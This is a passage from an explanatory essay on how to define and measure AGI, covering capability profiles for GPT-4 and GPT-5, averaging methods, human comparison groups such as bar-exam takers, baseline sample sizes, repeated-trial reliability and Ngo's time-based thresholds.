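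Their list is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which grew out of more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The model puts general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering word pairs, at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow it in some form, though it has critics.

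Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the broad abilities and made each worth up to 10 points, so the maximum total score is 100 per cent.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what the Congress of Vienna was for | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the spelling mistakes in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
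| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Sort a few nonsense words alphabetically | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
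| Speed | Copy text or react to a signal quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gets full marks in two domains and zero in a third, storing new information over days or weeks, which also matters for learning on the job. GPT-5 and GPT-4 both score 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts. GPT-5 scores 30 points higher than GPT-4 overall, and 10 of those points come from vision and hearing. GPT-4 could not process images or sound in this assessment, so a third of the gain reflects new kinds of input more than better thinking.

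The paper acknowledges that its equal weights are a choice. GPT-5's 57 points consist of 29 out of 30 for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and 28 out of 70 (40 per cent) for the other seven domains. Someone who thinks the first three domains should count for less than three tenths of general intelligence would therefore give GPT-5 a lower score, even if they accepted every test result.

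Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and they let anyone grade a system by hand with the best tests available. Developers would find it harder to train for questions that can change, but two graders can arrive at different totals for the same model. A score of 100 per cent means mastery of every domain, which is more than a university degree guarantees, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short.

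The website where Hendrycks and colleagues present their definition still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. The 57 per cent figure describes a 2025 model and is little guide to its successors. Scoring a newer model from published results is difficult. When the AGI Society reviewed GPT-6 Astra, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, it had to separate direct tests of Astra from earlier systems' results, from estimates, and from abilities for which it found no comparable test. Counting an untested ability as zero makes the total too low, but leaving it out lets a developer raise the total by not testing what the model does badly.

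### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues also arrived at ten, but with a different list. Eight are basic faculties:

- perception, which is taking in and processing sensory information
- generation, or producing text, speech, movements and computer actions
- attention, or focusing on what matters for the task
- learning from experience, study or instruction
- memory, which covers both storing and retrieving information
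- reasoning, or drawing valid conclusions
- metacognition, or knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, holding back an impulse and switching between approaches

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

The DeepMind list only partly overlaps with the Hendrycks list. It has no separate faculties for mathematics or for reading and writing, where GPT-5 has full marks, and it treats knowledge of the world as part of memory. It lists attention, metacognition and social cognition separately, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills over several domains. It also omits speed because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, and the paper recommends measuring it separately. Both lists draw on research into human cognition, so that research evidently doesn't settle how to divide up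 abilities or which ones deserve a tenth of the total.

Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They have not tested this, and the profiles in their paper describe imaginary systems. They say that existing benchmarks have large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Three of those four are not separate domains on the Hendrycks list, so a good score on that list would leave much of the Burnell list unmeasured.

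### What an average conceals

Suppose a system scores 60 per cent in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 54 per cent, a little over halfway to the target. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0 because one of the scores is 0. This is the same result as for a system that scores 0 in every domain.

The two means differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness, a property known as compensability. In an arithmetic mean, 10 extra points in mathematics cancel a loss of 10 points in memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that minds and machines don't work like that. People need working memory in order to reason, and an engineered system can often do no more than its weakest part allows. He therefore rescored both models with a family of means that runs from lenient to strict:

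$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *s* is the score in each of the *n* domains. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. The formula gives the geometric mean at 0 and the harmonic mean at −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24 per cent and GPT-4 a score of 7 per cent.

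| Value of *p* | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric) | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the range | 7 | 24 |

Fourati assumes that strengths can only partly make up for weaknesses, which lowers GPT-5's total from 58 to 24. The starting total of 58 is one point above the figure in the table of domains, a minor difference.

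GPT-5's geometric mean in this table is 16, even though it scores zero in one domain, because Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. Otherwise a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. The result depends heavily on the size of the replacement. If it were 1 per cent of full marks, the geometric mean would be about 39 and the overall score would be about 36 instead of 24. No test of memory is precise enough to distinguish a millionth from a hundredth, so the overall score of 24 is quite arbitrary.

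Most of the penalty also comes from one domain, memory storage. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30 per cent in this domain and is otherwise identical to GPT-5, and notes that its rating rises substantially. On his formula it would rise from 24 to about 55, while the ordinary average would rise by 3 points. A modest amount of this one ability would therefore remove most of the gap between the two methods, so GPT-5's low score mainly reflects its absence and isn't evidence of general unevenness.

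Fourati also compares these scores with results on other benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to the model's 24 per cent than to 58. GPT-4's 7 per cent is close to the 6 per cent it scored on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak support, because a percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles. Easier puzzles would have supported the higher figure just as well.

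Whether strengths can compensate for weaknesses depends on the task. A model with no long-term memory can use its large working memory instead, by rereading a long record of earlier work each time it starts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. The missing memory may not matter for a question that takes ten minutes to answer. No single value of *p* is right for both cases, so the profile of ten scores is more useful than any average of them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the profile for this reason, noting that a system with a total of 90 per cent and a score of zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia.

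### The jaggedness index

Another approach is to measure the unevenness itself and report it beside the level. Morris and colleagues do this by putting every result on a human scale. For each task *i* they take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ* and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*, which measures how widely people's scores spread:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

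A *z* of 1 means one standard deviation above the human average. To stop one extraordinary result from swamping the rest, they cap *z* at a limit such as 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the model's own *z* values over *N* tasks:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

*J* is 0 when a model's lead or deficit relative to people is the same on every task. The index measures how uneven a system is but not how good it is, so a program two standard deviations below people on every task would also score 0.

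The worked example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 15 problems, and ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of visual puzzles.

| | AIME 2025 | *z* | ARC-AGI-1 | *z* | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (22.8) | 0 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Google's newer model is both better and smoother on these figures, because its visual reasoning improved more than its mathematics. But Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method, and two tasks are too few to support a claim about a model's overall abilities. With two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two *z* values. A third task on which the newer model did badly could reverse the comparison.

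The human averages also come from different kinds of people, with an expert group for mathematics and a group closer to the general public for the visual baseline. Against the general public, both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and their indices would be about 2.0 and 1.3.

The tests also have ceilings. A perfect score gives a *z* of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 3 Pro had little room to improve on the mathematics test, so the gap was likely to close however its underlying abilities changed. A model with perfect scores on both tests would still have an index of 0.47, because the human averages and spreads differ between the tests.

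The paper treats the level of AGI as a floor, with peaks of ability above it. This is stricter than the "most tasks" rule in Levels of AGI and amounts to setting the required share, *q*, close to 100 per cent. The paper also suggests a reason to track the peaks separately. Morris and colleagues hypothesise that very jagged systems will tend to complement workers, who remain valuable where the machine is weak, while smoother ones may replace people quickly once they become cheaper. If so, filling a single gap could affect employment more than further improvement in an area where the system already excels.

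### Above the median in everything

The strictest common requirement is that a system do well in every domain at once. Burnell and colleagues describe one such profile, a system above the human median in all ten faculties. They say that this system would match at least half of their human sample, which is true for each faculty separately, but very few people would be above the median in all ten.

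Half of people are above the median in any one ability, so if the ten abilities were independent, 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The true share is higher because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5 (on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), the share is exactly 1 in 11. That correlation is about right for many batteries of intelligence tests, though nobody has measured it for DeepMind's ten faculties.

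On that estimate, about ten out of eleven people would fail a test that sounds like a description of an average person. There is a case for asking more of a machine. A person with a poor ear for rhythm can choose a job that doesn't require rhythm, and employers can build teams whose members cover for one another. A single system meant to replace any member of the team can't avoid its weaknesses in these ways. But this argument is about replacing a workforce, and it doesn't show that a system needs to be above average at everything to be as generally intelligent as a person.

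A lower floor would fit the purpose better, because the DeepMind hypothesis concerns serious weaknesses and someone at the 45th percentile for attention doesn't have one. The rule could instead require a system to be above the 10th percentile in every faculty. About 35 per cent of people would pass if the abilities were independent, and about 60 per cent would with correlations of 0.5. The rule would still exclude a system that cannot form memories.

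### A common factor in AI test scores

Psychologists can summarise a person's mental abilities in one number because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in 1904 and called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

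Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, with many gaps. His main analysis covers the 19 models that had results on all five core benchmarks, two in mathematics and one each in general knowledge, advanced science and programming. He calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. It accounted for 90 per cent, compared with the usual 40 to 60 per cent in people. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found about 66 per cent.

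Part of the 90 per cent comes from progress over time, because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, which makes any two tests correlate. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77 per cent, still high by human standards. When he compared models released close together, the common component explained 92 per cent of the differences among those from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77 per cent among those from April to September 2024. He attributes this drop, the "fall" in his title, to laboratories specialising in different things.

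That explanation is plausible, but each period has only seven models, and a couple of unusual ones could account for much of the change. Average scores also rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the periods. As models approach full marks, the differences between them shrink and chance matters more, which can weaken correlations even if no model specialises. Krakauer sees hints of a second factor in later models, which would separate deep reasoning from broad recall, but his statistical checks do not confirm it, and he has too few models to run them for the period after September 2024.

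Krakauer also argues that abilities trade off against one another beneath the common factor. After he subtracts that factor, seven of the ten correlations between the five tests are negative, and the average is −0.24. However, subtracting a common factor from five tests like these produces an average of about −0.25 regardless of the models' abilities. The tests contribute almost equally to the factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a positive remainder on one test must be offset by negative ones elsewhere. The pairs that stay positively correlated, such as hard mathematics with advanced science, are more informative than the average.

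A strong common factor does not show that a model is equally good at everything. Correlation measures whether models that do better on one test also do better on another, not how far either score is from a human's. Every model in a group could be superhuman at arithmetic and very poor at drawing, and the two scores could still be perfectly correlated.

The core benchmarks also leave out most of the abilities on the Hendrycks list, including vision, hearing and long-term memory storage. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the mathematics score rose from 4 to 10 while the memory storage score stayed at 0. An ability on which every model scores zero cannot correlate with any other, so Krakauer's results give no reason to expect memory to improve when mathematics does.

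## Depth: which humans set the bar

The gap between a system's score and a human's depends on which human is chosen, and AI companies seldom say who belongs to the reference group, *H*. Fletcher and Khan (2026) observe in *Pathways to AGI* that the definitions from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could all refer to the best person at each task, a random person or an average of all humanity. They also cite a remark by Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, that the company's model Claude codes about as well as its top software engineers. Few programmers could get a job in that group, so a system well below their level might still outperform most professional programmers.

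### Four reference groups

For each task, Morris and colleagues compare systems with the adults who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues use the same group for every task, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma in the United States). They want a broad sample, but they limit it to educated adults because they also want to know how systems will cope with real-world situations, and people usually develop the abilities needed for those situations in adulthood and with formal schooling.

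Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a "well-educated adult", which describes a typical person without specifying a sample. They count abilities that educated people often have, but not the combined knowledge of all such people or the specialised know-how that employers pay for.

Working professionals are the group that matters most to an employer. Fletcher and Khan describe the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, which doesn't use percentiles. An AI passes the test for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. The bar is therefore what the employer expects of an applicant, which may be well below the median performance of people already in the job.

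Translation shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. Suppose a country has 1,000 adults with an upper secondary education. Of these, 900 know no Portuguese, and the other 100 can read it and write good English. Ten of those 100 are professional translators. A system translates a Portuguese newspaper article into English better than any of the 900 could, and better than 85 of the 90 amateurs and five of the ten professionals.

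| Reference group | People | People the system beats | Percentile | Level on this task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with an upper secondary education | 1,000 | 990 | 99th | Exceptional |
| Adults who know both languages | 100 | 90 | 90th | Expert |
| Professional translators | 10 | 5 | 50th | Human-level |

All three rows describe the same translation. The "well-educated adult" has no row because most educated adults in this country can't read Portuguese, so a list of their usual abilities would probably not include the task.

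If a share *s* of a population has some skill, and a system beats everyone without the skill and a share *p* of those with it, the system's percentile in the whole population is

$$1 - s(1-p)$$

If 1 per cent of adults have a skill, even its weakest practitioner (*p* = 0) is at the 99th percentile of adults. A general sample therefore works badly for specialist knowledge of law, medicine and programming, which Burnell and colleagues include under memory. It works well for things that everyone does to some degree, such as remembering a list or ignoring a distraction, and most of DeepMind's ten faculties consist of such things.

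Comparing a system only with skilled people avoids that problem, but evaluators must then decide who counts as skilled. Someone who has finished an introductory programming course can program, in a sense, and a system will rank at a higher percentile if evaluators include such people than if they require two years of paid experience.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" is not a definition, because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or fixed budget of resources for the comparison. This is a good objection to the bare phrase, but it is much weaker once someone specifies the group, the tasks and the conditions. Majumdar's own formal definition of AGI holds only relative to a specified set of tasks and budget, and one could add a specified group of people in the same way.

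### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with a score of 298 out of 400, around the top 10 per cent of test takers. Many US states use the exam to license lawyers. Half the marks are for multiple-choice questions and half for essays.

The body that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain where its figure came from. Martínez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, found a likely source in a footnote to a draft paper by the researchers who ran the simulated exam. They had compared GPT-4 with people who took a February exam in Illinois. Many people who fail in July try again in February. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 takers in Illinois were repeating the exam. The median score, converted to the Uniform Bar Exam's scale, was about 264 in February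 and 282 in July.

Martínez worked out GPT-4's percentile against three other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July takers | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time takers who passed | 45 or 48 | 69 | 15 |

The last row has two figures for the whole exam because the abstract of *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance* gives 48 and the results section gives 45. The lower figure fits the method better. On Martínez's assumptions, GPT-4 outscores 62 per cent of first-time takers, and about 30 per cent of first-time takers score below 270, the most common pass mark. Subtracting those 30 from the 62 means that GPT-4 outscores 32 of every 70 who pass, or about 46 per cent.

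GPT-4's score is 298 in every row, but its rating for this exam on the Levels of AGI scale would fall from expert to just below human-level if the comparison group changed from February's takers to people qualified to practise. The New York State Bar Association article *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* quotes Martínez, who favours using first-time takers or, if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer, people who pass.

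Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), which covered an early version of Martínez's paper, reports that the original researchers, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito, did not accept the correction and called the 90th percentile conservative. They gave two reasons, neither of which addresses the repeat takers: they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores, and they had used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed law students' learning.

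Martínez's figures are estimates too. For the two lower rows, he assumed scores follow a bell curve and inferred its width from published pass rates and July results. He reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but found that the essay graders had departed from the official procedure, so the essay percentiles are uncertain in every row. The gap between February's takers and July's doesn't depend on any of this, though, and it accounts for 22 of the percentile points GPT-4 lost.

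### DeepMind's protocol

Burnell and colleagues propose a procedure in which the evaluators recruit the comparison group themselves. It has three steps:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each of the ten faculties. The tasks should stay private, so that the system can't have seen the answers, and should vary in difficulty and format. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
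2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, the same way of answering and the same tools.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms, and show the ten percentages together as a profile.

They describe three profiles. A system below the median in one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and is likely to struggle in at least some real situations. A system above the median in all ten faculties is likely to do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample in any of them.

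These profiles correspond only loosely to the Levels of AGI. None is set at the 90th percentile, so the Expert level has no counterpart. The weakest profile covers a wide range, from a system at the 5th percentile in every faculty to one at the 49th in one faculty and the 99th in the other nine.

Only about 1 person in 100,000 would have the strongest profile, which is the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, under the same assumptions that put 1 in 11 above the median in all ten. A sample of a few thousand would almost certainly include nobody with that profile. The protocol compares the system with the sample one faculty at a time, so it doesn't need such a person, but it does need enough people near the top of each faculty. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability, and they ask for further scrutiny before anyone draws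 conclusions from the strongest profile.

### How many people a high percentile needs

If evaluators pick *n* skilled adults at random, the chance that none of them belongs to the top 1 per cent is $0.99^n$. For 100 people this is 37 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of including at least one person from the top 1 per cent, evaluators need 299 people. For the top 10 per cent, they need 29.

Even if a sample of 100 random people includes somebody from the top 1 per cent, the evaluators don't know where the 99th percentile begins. The best person in the sample could easily be at the 97th percentile of the whole group or at the 99.9th. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to reach the highest human score in the sample, and noted that it is hard to put an error range on a maximum.

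If a system beats all 100 people, the evaluators can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that it is above roughly the 97th percentile, because a system at that percentile would beat 100 random people about 5 per cent of the time. This is enough to call the system expert, but not exceptional. To claim the 99th percentile with the same confidence, they would need it to beat 299 people out of 299. An exceptional system could easily fail this test, since even one at the 99.5th percentile would have a 78 per cent chance of losing to at least one of them.

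If three of the 100 people beat the system, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its percentile runs from about 91 to just above 99, so the result fits both expert and exceptional. The median is easier to test against. A system that beats 65 people out of 100 is somewhere between the 55th and the 74th percentile, which is clearly human-level. A sample large enough to test for the human-level threshold can therefore be too small to tell expert from exceptional.

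The number of people needed also grows with the number of specialist tasks, because each task needs its own group of skilled people. Fifty tasks from fifty professions would require recruiting nearly 15,000 people, including 299 patent lawyers and 299 heart surgeons.

A cheaper method is to assume a bell curve, as Martínez did, and calculate the 99th percentile from the average and the spread. But with 100 people, the calculated threshold could still fall anywhere from about the 97.4th to the 99.7th percentile, even if the bell curve is exactly right. Another cheaper method is to recruit people known to be outstanding, such as contest winners. This gives a demanding comparison, but nobody can say which percentile a contest winner represents without knowing how good the people who never entered are.

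Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to avoid testing new samples of people. They take published results from school and reasoning tests, describe the test takers to a language model, and ask it to estimate what share of the world's population would get each question right. They use these estimates to calibrate a set of difficulty scales. In the scales' original design, a tenth as many people succeed at each level as at the one below, so 1 to 10 per cent succeed at one level and 0.1 to 1 per cent at the next.

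To check the method, they had models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as the younger participants. On one set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by only 3 or 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international test of schoolchildren, they were off by 12 to 16. The TIMSS predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse. The tests also contain little that would separate the top 1 per cent of skilled adults from the top 10 per cent, since many of the questions were written for children. The method may eventually give a decent world average, but it is a poor substitute for data on actual experts, such as the 299 surgeons.

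### Pay, time and effort

Many benchmarks have no human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a sample of people on the same tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark papers for language models, counted 146 that presented a human baseline and 305 that did not. Another 2025 review, by Wei and colleagues and cited by Romero and colleagues, found that baselines often come from small samples of people who were easy to recruit, that people and models often answer different sets of questions, and that many papers give no margin of error.

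Many baselines are also a single average. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Romero and colleagues report that experts average about 70 per cent and leading models score 85 to 88 per cent. Those models beat the average expert, but they could be at the 75th percentile of experts or the 99th, depending on how much the experts' scores vary.

Developers' own reports have similar gaps. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, complain that some reports place a model "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. Under their proposed reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, a developer that uses a human baseline should state who the people were, how it recruited them, how they scored, how their test differed from the model's and how it got them to perform well. The standard covers only reporting, so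 a developer could meet it with a very weak baseline, though readers could then see that it was weak.

How well people perform depends on their incentives. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) draws its human results from 424 online workers, who earned £15 an hour and completed an average of 18 items in 53 minutes, or about three minutes and 75 pence per item. The same people might do much better with half an hour per item and a bonus for right answers, so a system that beats these results has only been shown to beat people working quickly.

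Low effort can be hard to tell from low ability. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), researchers had 517 online participants explore small simulated worlds, with 20 people attempting each problem. Scores varied a lot, which the researchers attributed largely to effort, so they defined "human" performance as the 80th-percentile score on each problem. This removes the people who weren't trying, but it also creates a composite who may outperform every real participant. If a test consists of all-or-nothing problems and five of the 20 people solve each one, the average participant scores 25 per cent and the composite scores 100.

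*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan research experiments, has a much stronger baseline. It recruited 24 researchers with experience in the relevant fields, many from leading laboratories, and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt set the bar. The participants were well qualified, but there were few of them. If only two people attempt a task and a system beats both, the result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the system is above the 22nd percentile of such researchers on that task. A claim about the 99th percentile needs both better participants and more of them, and money spent on one is not available for the other.

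Fairness is one argument for preparing and motivating the people a model is compared with. Developers often spend weeks on the instructions and software that get the best out of a model. If they then compare it with unprepared people on a flat hourly rate, they are comparing a machine at its best with people well below theirs. Ordinary effort may be the right standard for a question about everyday office work, but most definitions of AGI concern what a system *can* do, and the equivalent for people is what they can do when they try.

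### When people use AI too

Evaluators also have to decide which tools people may use. The online workers in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* could look things up with AI as long as they didn't rely on it exclusively. This rule makes sense for a study of how people and machines can help each other, but it makes the scores hard to interpret as a measure of human ability, because each one reflects an unknown mix of the person's work and the AI's.

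If the people who set the bar may use AI, the bar also rises whenever AI improves. Anyone with access to a system can submit its answer, so in principle no system can outscore everyone who has access to it. A threshold defined this way might stay out of reach however capable machines became.

One reply is that the human standard has always changed with people's tools. Nobody compares accounting software with accountants who lack calculators, and a test that bans AI may soon measure programmers under conditions in which none of them work. For an employer, the useful comparison is between the system alone and a person working with it. If the system does as well alone, the person adds nothing and the system can do the job by itself.

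That reply doesn't help someone who wants to compare machines with human ability. For this purpose, Burnell and colleagues would give people at least the same tools as the system. They also warn that tools can spoil a test for people and systems alike, since a history quiz no longer measures memory if the test-taker can search the web. The same-tools rule is clear for search engines and calculators, but less clear when a system can call on other AI systems, because people given the same access would no longer be an unaided baseline.

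*TasteVal* has both human researchers and AI systems use the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, for their programming, with the same limits on time and computing power. The researchers may not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, which are the abilities the test is meant to measure. A better coding model would help both sides, so it need not raise the bar for judgement. But the human results apply only to that coding model, so if the designers replace it, they will have to test the researchers again.

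## Reliability and task length

Evaluators place an AI agent at a percentile by comparing its score with people's scores, but the agent's score can change from one attempt to the next. Language models generate text partly at random, so an agent given the same instructions twice may repair a program on one run and break it on the other.

Average success is the share of all attempts that succeed. Consistency is how regularly a system succeeds when it repeats the same task, and severity is how much harm its failures do. Systems with the same average success can differ greatly in consistency and severity.

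### Any success or every success

Researchers describe repeated attempts with two measures that have confusingly similar names. Pass@*k* is the probability that a system succeeds at least once in *k* tries. Pass^*k* is the probability that it succeeds in all *k*. If each try has the same chance of success, *p*, and the tries are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

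For a system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the two measures soon move far apart.

| Tries (*k*) | At least one success (pass@*k*) | Success every time (pass^*k*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 73% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 59% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 35% |

The choice between pass@*k* and pass^*k* depends on whether anyone can tell which attempts succeeded. A programmer with good automatic tests can let an agent try ten times and keep a version that passes, so pass@*k* is the relevant measure. Pass^*k* is the one to use when an agent pays invoices all day and nobody checks them.

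A system that averages 90 per cent may not match the figures in the table. It might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth. Its pass@10 and pass^10 would then both be 90 per cent, because repeating a task would never change the result. Users could learn which task to do themselves, which they can't do if the failures are random.

Real agents seem to be somewhere in between. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^*k* for the number of runs METR did was therefore about a third, and its pass@*k* about two thirds. If every task had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded in six runs out of six on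 only 1 task in 64. Many of its failures were consistent, so running it again or asking a second copy to help would not have fixed them.

A few runs cannot establish high reliability. METR now runs each task six times, but six successes show with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of success is above about 61 per cent. Showing that it is above 99 per cent, at the same confidence level, takes 299 successes in a row.

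*Research acceleration* (2026), a November update from OpenAI on its own use of AI, estimates how often the company's coding agents completed real research tasks without human help. It groups the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that part of the improvement since March may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. The figures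 are averages over different tasks, so they don't measure how often an agent would succeed twice at the same one.

### One disaster in a hundred runs

An AI accountant might do better work than 90 per cent of human accountants in 99 runs out of 100, but delete the client's records in the other run. It would look expert by the percentile rule, but few firms would want to let it work on their books unsupervised.

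This problem would barely lower the system's score on most benchmarks. If the system normally scores 95 out of 100 and gets 0 on the one run in 100 where it deletes the records, its average is still just over 94. Deleting the records lowers the average no more than submitting a blank answer would.

Putting a price on the failures gives a different picture. Let each job be worth £1,000 when a human expert does it properly and £1,100 when the system does. The system has a disaster once in 100 jobs and the expert once in 1,000, and each disaster costs *L* pounds instead of earning anything. The average value of a job is then

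$$\text{system: } 1089 - \frac{L}{100} \qquad\qquad \text{expert: } 999 - \frac{L}{1000}$$

The firm does equally well with the system or the expert when *L* is £10,000. It does better with the system if disasters cost less than that and with the expert if they cost more, even though the system outperforms the expert on 99 jobs out of 100.

The harm from a serious failure depends on the job and on who is there to catch mistakes, so it's awkward to include in a general measure of capability. A separate limit on how often serious failures happen would be simpler. For example, a system could count as expert at a task only if its average performance reached the 90th percentile and it had serious failures no more often than experts do. The AI accountant would miss this threshold because it has ten times as many serious failures as human accountants. It would pass if they also deleted the records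 once in 100 jobs.

Reliability matters even when AGI is defined by what a system *can* do. This system can do accounts, but avoiding disasters is a large part of being good at many jobs. A surgeon who operated brilliantly but lost ten times as many patients as other surgeons would not count as an expert.

Rare failures are hard to detect in testing. A system that fails badly in 1 of every 100 runs on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 test runs without a bad failure. Evaluators would also need to know how often people fail badly, and measuring a human rate of 1 in 1,000 takes thousands of attempts. If the same system did 100,000 jobs a day in use, it would fail badly about 1,000 times a day.

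### Time as a threshold

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If a job has ten steps and the agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, it completes the whole job only 35 per cent of the time. The length of task a system can handle is therefore another possible way to set a threshold.

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo proposed replacing the single threshold with a scale based on time. He calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A one-second AGI would have to answer trivia questions, recognise objects in pictures, tell whether a sentence is grammatical, know what happens if you push a string, and do other tasks of this kind. A one-minute AGI would also have to beat people at tasks that need a little thought, such as answering questions about a short text.

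Ngo's definition requires a system to beat most experts who are given a set amount of time. It does not specify which tasks count, how long the system itself may take or how often it must win.

His thresholds are ordered by difficulty as long as the tasks stay the same. An expert with an hour should do at least as well as the same expert with a minute, so a system that beats the expert with an hour also beats the expert with a minute. However, the natural choice of tasks changes with *t*. Nobody needs an hour to say what happens to the string, and a system could be good at day-long programming projects but still get the string wrong.

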